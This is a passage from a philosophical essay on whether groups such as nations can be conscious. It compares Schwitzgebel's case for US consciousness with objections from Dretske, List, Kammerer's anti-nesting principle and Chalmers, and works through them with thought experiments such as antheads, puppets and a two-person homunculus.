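This weakens Schwitzgebel's suggestion that national representations are natural. A parliament is natural in the sense that living things produced it, as beavers produce dams. But Dretske calls a representation natural only if its function doesn't come from people's purposes, and members of parliament act with purposes. Schwitzgebel may be right that Dretske drew the distinction in the wrong place, but he needs to give a reason for drawing it elsewhere.

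But some national representations might be natural even in Dretske's sense. Suppose that people on a stormy coast haul their boats ashore whenever the terns leave, because they think fishing without terns is unlucky. The terns actually leave when the air pressure drops, which usually means a storm is coming. Villages with this custom kept their boats and grew, while villages without it lost their boats and disappeared. Selection has thus given the custom the function of responding to storms. No villager ever intended that function, although the villagers' beliefs are involved every time they haul in the boats.

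If nations have even a few customs like this, not all of their representations are conventional. Dretske's objection would then not exclude nations on the narrow reading. It would still exclude them on the wide reading, but only because that reading counts the villagers' involvement as a reason to call the custom conventional, which seems wrong.

### When insiders change a label

Collective acceptance does look like labelling done by insiders, because a vote to move the boundary would not move the stones, just as a new leaflet did not move the mercury in the resold tube. But the vote would change where people walked, planted crops and posted guards.

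Suppose the coastguard of a small island flies a red flag when the waves are dangerously high. After a pirate raid, the islanders agree that the red flag will now mean an enemy ship. The next time it goes up, they run to the harbour with guns instead of hauling in their boats. The island behaves differently because the people who changed the meaning are also the people who respond to the flag. If a passing sailor writes in her log that the red flag means surrender, the island's behaviour doesn't change.

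Ma and Kanai distinguish labels from causal organisation. The sailor changes only a label. When the islanders change a label, they also change which events on the island cause which others, as someone does when rewiring a circuit.

The labelling intuition was plausible because an outsider's label doesn't change the thing it labels. The islanders' decision could change how the island is organised, so the intuition doesn't support the general version of the independence criterion. But it doesn't follow that an agreement among insiders could produce an experience. Schwitzgebel and his critics disagree about whether any organisation of people is enough for that.

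Being an insider also matters less than it seems. If the islanders agreed to call the flag "the island's blush" and kept responding to it as before, their label would have no more effect than the sailor's. But outsiders could reorganise the island. An occupying army might write its constitution, train its coastguard and leave. Once the islanders ran these institutions themselves, it would be strange if the island's capacity for experience depended on whether foreigners had written the rules.

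The original antheads did not provide a test case, but a variation on them does. Suppose that in most antheads the insects instinctively release a certain scent near predators, and the scent makes other insects set the legs running. In one anthead, the insects are clever enough to hold meetings and have agreed that the scent will mean "predator". Both kinds of anthead run from the same lion, and both say afterwards that they were terrified. On the narrow reading of Dretske's objection, the scent is a natural representation in the first kind and a conventional one in the second, but it is hard to believe that only one of them was really afraid.

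This example counts against the narrow reading only for someone who already thinks antheads can be conscious. Dretske might accept the result, since he accepts that Davidson would feel a burn and Swampman would not. He could also say that the clever insects' anthead has other representations with natural functions, so it could be conscious even if it lacked fear.

Another difficulty is that we can make almost anyone an insider by drawing a larger boundary. For example, we could define a single system that consists of the tube and the shop owner who sold it as a thermometer. That system includes the person who gives the mercury its meaning, but hardly anyone would infer that it feels warm in addition to whatever the owner feels. Schwitzgebel can reply that the owner and the tube are not properly integrated. That is a good reply, but it means that integration matters more than whether the person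 who supplies the meaning is inside the system.

The boundary of a nation isn't obvious either. In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) would include all the citizens and residents, their computers and other artefacts, and perhaps the air between them, but not the land or the unharvested crops. He doubts that people have this entity in mind when they talk about the United States, since they may mean the government, the nation or the land. He raises this doubt against the philosopher François Kammerer, who holds that a whole isn't conscious if it depends on its parts' conscious representations of it.

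The same point makes citizens a little more like the insects. A woman who fills in a census form or obeys a judge helps to sustain the function of an office, but she need not assign any meaning to the vast entity Schwitzgebel describes, or even have thought of it.

### Agents without experiences

Groups may lack consciousness even if depending on insiders doesn't rule it out. List, who wrote a book on group agency with the philosopher Philip Pettit, argues that organised groups can be agents but have little or no experience.

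List defines an agent as a system that represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both. The shoppers in a supermarket do not form an agent. Two people who carry a piano downstairs act together without creating a further agent, because we can explain what they do by their own intentions. A company can be an agent, List says, because economists' successful theories explain how firms behave by attributing beliefs and aims to the firms themselves. He thinks we should normally accept that the things in our best scientific theories exist.

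In a similar example from Schwitzgebel, an army lands on a beach because it offers the clearest route to the capital. Explaining the landing by listing the motives of every general, sergeant and private would be far more complicated.

List also thinks groups can be conscious in the sense of having access to information. The FBI, for example, can be aware of a fact during an investigation. His university has something like sleep, since its offices close for the vacation and it then responds only to emergencies, such as a scandal in the press. But all of this could be true without there being anything it is like to be the FBI or the university.

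His argument against group experience uses integrated information theory, but he needs only the claim that a high level of consciousness requires a high level of integration. To estimate how integrated a system is, we look for the division into two parts that makes what happens in each part depend least on the other. If that dependence is very small, the system is poorly integrated.

List thinks we can divide most organisations this way. Their departments work largely on their own. If half the members of a company's board started voting at random, the other half could adjust and keep the company running fairly well. Most of an organisation's thinking also happens inside individual people. Chalmers suggested a similar objection to Schwitzgebel. List concludes that a typical group agent is much less integrated than the brain of a rat or a mouse.

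List adds that the theory does not allow a group and its members to be conscious at the same time, and brains are presumably more integrated than the groups people belong to. Schwitzgebel rejects the rule that both cannot be conscious. In a large enough election, organised in the right way, one more postal ballot could make the nation more integrated than its voters' brains. Under that rule, all the voters would suddenly lose consciousness, although they would go on talking and acting as before.

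List's reasons don't concern where a group's representations come from. A nation full of customs like the one about the terns might still be too loosely connected to have experiences, while one in which every representation depended on collective acceptance might be integrated enough. If List is right about the groups we know, we can deny that they are conscious without relying on Dretske's objection.

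But his case is far from conclusive, because nobody has measured how integrated a nation is. That would require knowing exactly how all its parts affect one another, and List reports a conjecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the calculation is, in general, too hard for large systems. Schwitzgebel's figure of 10^14 does not settle the matter either, because it is a count of connections and does not measure how much depends on them.

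In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer argues that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly. He thinks groups could, at least in principle, be integrated enough to have experiences, though these would probably be very different from their members'. This is compatible with List's conclusion about existing groups, since List allows that a science-fiction group might be much more integrated than a company or a court.

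Surveys do not help much. List cites a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, in which people were much more willing to say that a group intended something than that it felt something. He also cites a study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues, which suggests that the reluctance to attribute feelings to groups depends partly on culture.

Whether groups are conscious could affect what rights they have. List holds that an oil company is responsible for its spills but has only those rights that serve the interests of individuals. He supports this limit on its rights partly by arguing that groups have little or no experience. Schwitzgebel asks whether Exxon-Mobil is also conscious if the United States is, and whether such entities would then have rights. He says he doesn't know.

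## A puppet, a car with a driver and other wholes run by a mind inside or behind them

When the United States imposes an embargo, the thoughts of its officials explain much of what happens. Similarly, a puppeteer's thoughts explain what his puppet does. If a dog barks and the puppet drops its hat, we conclude that the puppeteer heard the dog and pulled the string, not that the puppet was startled.

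A mind can run something from outside, as a puppeteer does a puppet, or from inside, as a driver does a car. The car slows down for cyclists, avoids a flooded road and turns back after half a mile because someone has left her laptop at home. Schwitzgebel presumes that the driver is conscious, but that the car and driver together do not have a further consciousness. The driver is as much a part of this whole as a citizen is of a nation, so a whole needs more than a mind inside it to have experiences.

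### When another mind explains the behaviour

Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a general rule for such cases: when a thing's behaviour and organisation make it seem conscious, we should ascribe consciousness to it only if we cannot explain that behaviour and organisation by the mental states of other subjects. Kammerer thinks this is why people hesitate to ascribe experiences to a puppet, or genuine thoughts to books and computers.

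The rule works well for books. A novel may contain the sentence "I am lonely", but the novelist's mind explains why it is there. The rule fits computers less well. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that none of its designers ever multiplied. The designers' thoughts explain why its answers are generally right, but no one had to think of this particular answer for it to appear. The rule would also cover far too much if any contribution from another mind were enough. A father's wishes may explain why his daughter plays the violin, but she is still conscious of the music.

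The rule is also about when to ascribe consciousness, not which things have it. Suppose an actress at a party wears an earpiece and repeats whatever a writer in the next room tells her to say. The writer's mind explains her witty conversation, so the conversation is poor evidence of what she is thinking. But she is still conscious all evening and can feel, for example, that her shoes hurt. Discovering the writer removes one reason to ascribe thoughts to the actress, but it gives us no reason to deny that she has any. The puppet seems different only because we never had any other reason to think it could feel.

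### Kammerer's principle

Kammerer also defends an "anti-nesting principle", one of several which say that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts, or cannot have them under certain conditions. A simple example is Putnam's rule that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can separately feel pain. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, recalls Block's objection that, taken literally, this rule might imply that pregnant women cannot feel pain. Kammerer thinks Putnam's mistake was perhaps to count everything inside a being, when only parts that help it function should matter.

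His own version is called the Sophisticated Anti-Nesting Principle. It adds an exception to any theory on which a certain functional organisation, roughly what a thing's parts do and how they affect one another, is enough for a certain conscious state. A whole with that organisation still lacks the conscious state if at least one of its parts has a job that meets two conditions:

- (A) The job requires the part to have conscious states about the whole, such as beliefs about what it is or wishes about what it should do.
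- (B) If no part did a job of that kind, the whole would no longer have an organisation that is enough for the conscious state.

For example, a driver has to think about where the car is and where it should go, and if nobody did this, the car would leave the road. Kammerer applies the principle to several harder cases, including antheads, in which insects do the work of nerve cells, and Block's tiny people.

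| Case | Does a part's job require conscious thoughts about the whole? | Would the whole lose its organisation without such a part? | What the principle implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthead | No, the insects have no thoughts about it | No, nerve cells could do the insects' work | It can be conscious |
| Woman with tiny people in place of some nerve cells | Perhaps, if they do the work with her in mind | No, nerve cells did the same work before | She can be conscious |
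| United States | Yes, citizens think about the country and what it should do | Yes | It is not conscious |
| Group whose members don't know it exists | No | No | It can be conscious |
| Woman whose tiny occupants make her discuss a theorem | Yes, they have to plan what she will say | Yes, as far as the theorem is concerned | She is conscious, but not of any thoughts about the theorem |

"Can be conscious" means only that the principle does not rule out consciousness. We would still need a theory of consciousness to determine whether the anthead's organisation is enough.

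Kammerer excludes the United States because he thinks its behavior depends on its citizens' thoughts about it. If nerve cells or simple computers replaced the citizens, or if the citizens had no idea that they formed a group, the country would not behave in the complex ways that led Schwitzgebel to consider it conscious.

Kammerer allows that people may already belong to a conscious group without knowing it. Finding out would not end the group's experiences, but changes in the members' behaviour caused by that knowledge could not give the group new ones. Suppose the trades in a market happen to be organised in a way that makes the market feel dim alarm whenever prices fall. If the traders discovered this and organised a campaign to make the market feel proud as well, the alarm could continue, but on his principle the market would feel no pride.

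### A theorem she cannot understand

In the last case in the table, very clever tiny people have replaced some of a woman's nerve cells. They decide to make her talk about a theorem that no normal human could understand, and she lectures on it fluently. According to Kammerer, she has no conscious thoughts about the theorem, but she keeps her ordinary experiences and probably gains the experience of hearing herself talk about it.

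An anonymous reviewer of Kammerer's paper suggested a harder version, in which the tiny people change her brain to insert a conscious thought about the theorem. It is hard to see why the thought would be less conscious because they caused it. Kammerer replies that the answer depends on whether they have to keep intervening.

If they change her brain once, and she can then discuss the theorem without their help, Kammerer agrees that her thoughts about it are conscious. Like surgery, their intervention changes how her brain works without becoming part of how it works. But if she can discuss the theorem only while they continue to intervene, he denies that she has conscious thoughts about it, because their actions then partly constitute her "thoughts" and don't just cause them.

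The distinction is sensible, but the example doesn't fit condition (A) very well. The woman doesn't understand the theorem, and the tiny people make up for this by thinking about the theorem, not about her. Suppose they are mathematicians who don't know that they are inside anyone, and the messages they send one another about the proof happen to stimulate the nerves that move her tongue. This makes it no easier to believe that she understands what she is saying. But none of them needs to think about her, so the principle no longer gives us a reason to deny that she does.

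Kammerer's general rule handles this better, because it covers any mental states of other subjects that explain her behaviour. He could treat his principle as one application of the rule and add a second principle for cases like this. But the new principle would have to avoid excluding the antheads. If the insects have minds of their own, however simple, what they sense and want helps to explain everything an anthead does.

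### Groups that the principle leaves alone

In his 2016 reply, Schwitzgebel objects that the principle may still allow some real groups to be conscious. He chose the United States because it seemed the most plausible example, but his main claim is that if materialism is true, some groups that exist or that people could easily arrange are probably conscious. The principle excludes only groups that depend on their members' thoughts about them. The farmers, bakers and shoppers who set the price of bread need to think only about their own bread and money, so the principle would not exclude an economy that had the right organisation for experience.

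Kammerer considers it an advantage that his principle permits some group consciousness. He can fairly say that he has answered Schwitzgebel's best example and that Schwitzgebel must now find another, but this won't satisfy a materialist who wants a reason to deny that any existing group has experiences.

Schwitzgebel also doubts that citizens think about the entity he has in mind, which includes their computers and perhaps the air between them. Kammerer replies, fairly convincingly, that people can think about something without knowing exactly what it is. Sailors who believed whales were fish were still thinking about whales. He could add that if citizens were thinking about something entirely different, it would be surprising if their thoughts made Schwitzgebel's entity act so coherently. This argument is less convincing, because shoppers help to coordinate an economy without thinking about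 it.

The principle also requires the thoughts to be conscious. Schwitzgebel notes that someone might deny that people consciously represent anything as complex as a nation, or that doing so helps them with important tasks. A clerk, for example, can check passports while thinking about lunch. Kammerer might reply that the legislators who wrote the passport rules had to think about the country. But if they have since retired, their work seems to resemble the surgeon's single intervention, which Kammerer does not count. He needs people who must keep thinking about the nation, such as a president in a crisis.

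### Leo and the Tonga Trench

Schwitzgebel's next objection is about what it means for a job to require a thought. He imagines that Leo belongs to a conscious group and manages its video feeds from one sector of the Tonga Trench in the Pacific. The group sees that sector partly through Leo's work.

On Monday, Leo doesn't know about the group. On Tuesday he learns about it, but he works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but he thinks the group would lose sight of the sector if he did, so he feels obliged to continue. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that thought to motivate him. On all four days, he processes the feeds in the same way, and the group says and does the same things.

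On Wednesday, however, Leo works only because he thinks about the group. If his job therefore requires the thought, the group stops seeing the sector on Wednesday and sees it again on Thursday. It is hard to believe that Leo's mood could make this difference when it affects nothing else in the group.

Kammerer can reply that condition (A) concerns the job, not Leo's reasons for doing it. Leo did the job on Monday without thinking about the group, so the job doesn't require the thought on Wednesday either. On this reading, the group sees the sector all week. This seems the better reading of the principle, since Kammerer says the requirement must come from the nature of the part's role.

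But Schwitzgebel thinks a stricter reading could make the condition almost impossible to meet. In a draft from February 2016, he argued that functionalists believe any task can be divided into simple steps, none of which presumably requires consciousness. This doesn't show that the whole task can be done without consciousness. A woman can plan a holiday without any single nerve cell being conscious, but a functionalist may still think that anything able to plan as she does would be conscious.

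By April, Schwitzgebel had a better argument based on Kammerer's own principle. Suppose we replace every citizen with a figure that looks and behaves exactly like her. A crew of tiny people inside each figure steers it by thinking about what it should do. On Kammerer's principle, the figure has no conscious thoughts about the United States. But it votes, pays taxes and argues about foreign policy as the citizen did. So the citizen's job does not require consciousness, which means that condition (A) isn't met and the principle doesn't exclude the United States.

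Kammerer could answer that to make the figure argue about US foreign policy, somebody in the crew has to think about the United States. The crew members are parts of the United States too, so the country still depends on conscious thoughts about it. He would only have to reword condition (A) to cover thoughts in a part or in anything inside that part. Replacing the crew with figures that had crews of their own would only move the thoughts down another level.

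Driverless cars raise a more ordinary problem. They already carry passengers through city traffic, so driving doesn't seem to require conscious thoughts about the car. Kammerer can reply that avoiding cyclists is probably not enough for consciousness. A car with a human driver seems to have a richer mind, because the driver can also complain about the traffic and decide to go to the beach. Perhaps anything that could do all of this would have to be conscious.

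This reply is harder to give about a nation, which uses only a small part of what each citizen can do. Kammerer considers replacing citizens with nerve cells or simple computers, but a more complex machine might check passports and process tax returns without being conscious. His conclusion about the United States therefore depends on how much of the country's work such machines could do, which he does not examine.

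Schwitzgebel expects the same kind of problem wherever Kammerer draws the line. If a whole can keep its organisation while it gains or loses experiences, someone could turn those experiences on and off without affecting anything it says or does. Kammerer already accepts something close to this in the theorem case. Two women could give the same lecture, one after a single intervention and the other with continual help from her occupants, and only the first would have conscious thoughts about the theorem.

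### Does one explanation leave no room for another?

Kammerer supports his general rule by appealing to simplicity. We ascribe consciousness partly to explain behaviour, and if citizens' minds already explain what a nation does, a national mind seems unnecessary.

Schwitzgebel replies that this reasoning could threaten ordinary human minds. In principle, we could explain everything a woman does by describing her cells, just as we could explain a broken window by the particles in the baseball that hit it. Few people conclude that she has no mind or that baseballs don't break windows. Roelofs makes a similar point about a table, which has no effects beyond those of its legs and top. People who believe in the legs and top don't usually think it extravagant to believe in the table as well.

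Kammerer's rule covers only explanations that cite other subjects' mental states, and on the usual view cells have no mental states. But Schwitzgebel asks why simplicity should matter for minds when it doesn't for baseballs. Without a reason, we may like the rule only because it excludes the United States. The simpler explanation can also be the one about the group. For example, it is simpler to explain where an army lands by its route to the capital than by every soldier's motives.

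We have a reason to treat minds differently, because finding another mind behind some behaviour affects what we can infer from it. We stop believing that a puppet was startled once we learn about the puppeteer, but we still believe that a friend was startled after learning about her nerve cells.

This supports the rule as advice about evidence, but Schwitzgebel's argument for national consciousness relies on more than behaviour. He argues that the United States has the kind of organisation that materialists consider sufficient for consciousness. If they are right, it shouldn't matter whether citizens' thoughts help to explain how the country came to be organised that way. Kammerer must say that this organisation is enough in a rabbit but not in a nation that depends on such thoughts. The puppet example doesn't support that distinction, because nobody thinks a puppet has this kind of organisation.

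He could also distinguish simplicity in what exists from simplicity in how we describe it. We say that a woman is sitting on one chair, although many collections of atoms differ from that chair by a single atom. We can keep our descriptions simple in this way without doubting that chairs exist. But those collections are almost the same object, whereas a nation and one of its citizens are very different. A house and one of its bricks are a better comparison, and we readily say that both exist.

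Kammerer admits that his principle may still seem somewhat arbitrary. He points out that under any theory of consciousness, we can ask why experience occurs in one case and not another. But adding an exception to a theory adds something else that needs explaining.

Roelofs suggests that anti-nesting principles attract people because of a different idea, that a mind cannot be merely a combination of other minds. If a man's gut contained a parasite that felt hunger, his own experience would not have to include the parasite's. Someone can therefore find it mysterious how minds could combine into one and still accept that a conscious being may have conscious parts. Roelofs thinks that minds can combine, and that minds made of other minds may be quite common.

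### Two people in a mammoth's hump

Chalmers suggested another reason why the United States might lack consciousness, though he did not commit himself to it. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers*, explains that the country's complex abilities, such as spying on its neighbours or watching for dangerous asteroids, may come largely from the abilities of individual people and only a little from the relations between them. Perhaps a conscious being's complex abilities have to come mostly from the relations between its parts.

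To show why this is attractive, Schwitzgebel describes a "two-seater homunculus", which behaves like a single intelligent being but has two small people inside it instead of a brain. They control it together, talking very fast. In his 2015 paper, the creature is an anthead with two people in its hump instead of ten million insects. Plausibly, each person has experiences and the creature has none beyond theirs. The two people do nearly all the thinking separately, and their conversation only coordinates it.

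Schwitzgebel replies that the suggestion excludes the United States only if none of the country's relevant abilities come largely from relations between people, and no conscious being can owe such abilities largely to its parts.

He thinks it would be risky to accept the first claim without solid evidence, because a single ability could refute it. A court shows how relations between people can matter. Suppose three judges must decide whether a document was a contract and whether a builder broke its terms. One judge answers yes to both. Another thinks it was a contract but the builder kept to it, and the third thinks he broke its terms but it was not a contract. If the court votes on each question separately, the builder loses both votes two to one, although two of the three judges think he should win. The result depends on how the court combines their opinions. But the judges did most of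 the thinking, so this is only a small step towards the kind of ability Schwitzgebel needs.

He argues against the second claim with the example of a rabbit that spots a snake. The rabbit's visual system may do most of the work of detecting the snake and then send the result to the rest of the animal. Similarly, "global workspace" theories of human consciousness hold that specialised systems in the brain do most of our cognitive work and feed their results into a shared workspace, which makes them available to the other systems. If such a theory is right, people are conscious even though they owe many of their abilities to their parts.

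Kammerer claims that his principle keeps the attractive part of Chalmers's suggestion and avoids this reply. The rabbit's visual system does a lot of work, but nobody thinks it has conscious thoughts about the rabbit.

Another difficulty with Chalmers's suggestion is that the answer depends on how we divide the whole. If we divide the two-seater into two people, its parts do almost everything, but if we divide it into their nerve cells, each part does very little and the relations between the cells do almost everything. The same is true of the United States, so to exclude it we would need a reason to divide it into people rather than cells. We might say that people are the right parts because they are conscious, but then the suggestion becomes much more like an anti-nesting principle.

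Schwitzgebel also warns against drawing conclusions about the United States from the two-seater, since two people exchange little information compared with 300 million. In this respect the country is more like an ordinary anthead. But its people are as clever as those in the two-seater, and far cleverer than insects. The number of parts alone can't show which similarity matters. If a thousand people took one-minute turns steering the creature, it would have many more parts but wouldn't be any more likely to have experiences of its own.

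### How these objections differ from Dretske's

The wide reading of Dretske's objection applies to any dependence on someone else's conscious states. Kammerer's principle applies only to certain conscious thoughts that parts have about the whole, and Chalmers's suggestion concerns how much work the parts do, whether or not they are conscious. Kammerer's and Chalmers's proposals therefore avoid some of the results that made Dretske's objection hard to accept.

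The villagers who haul in their boats when the terns leave do not need to think about the village, so Kammerer can accept that this custom might contribute to a group's experience. The wide reading of Dretske's objection excludes it. Kammerer can also say that the anthead whose insects agreed on the meaning of a scent feels fear. The narrow reading puts this in doubt, because insects in other antheads respond to the scent in the same way by instinct.

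Dretske's theory also implies that the lighthouse keeper has no experience. Kammerer's principle doesn't imply this, because the engineer who built her isn't part of her and his work is finished. Chalmers's suggestion doesn't either, because her abilities depend on interactions among many simple nerve cells.

Suppose the engineer had fitted her with a radio and used it to control her every word and movement from the mainland. Under Kammerer's general rule, we should not treat her conversation as a sign of her own thoughts. But if she touched the hot lamp, the nerves in her hand would respond as before, and she might be in pain while he made her say that she felt fine.
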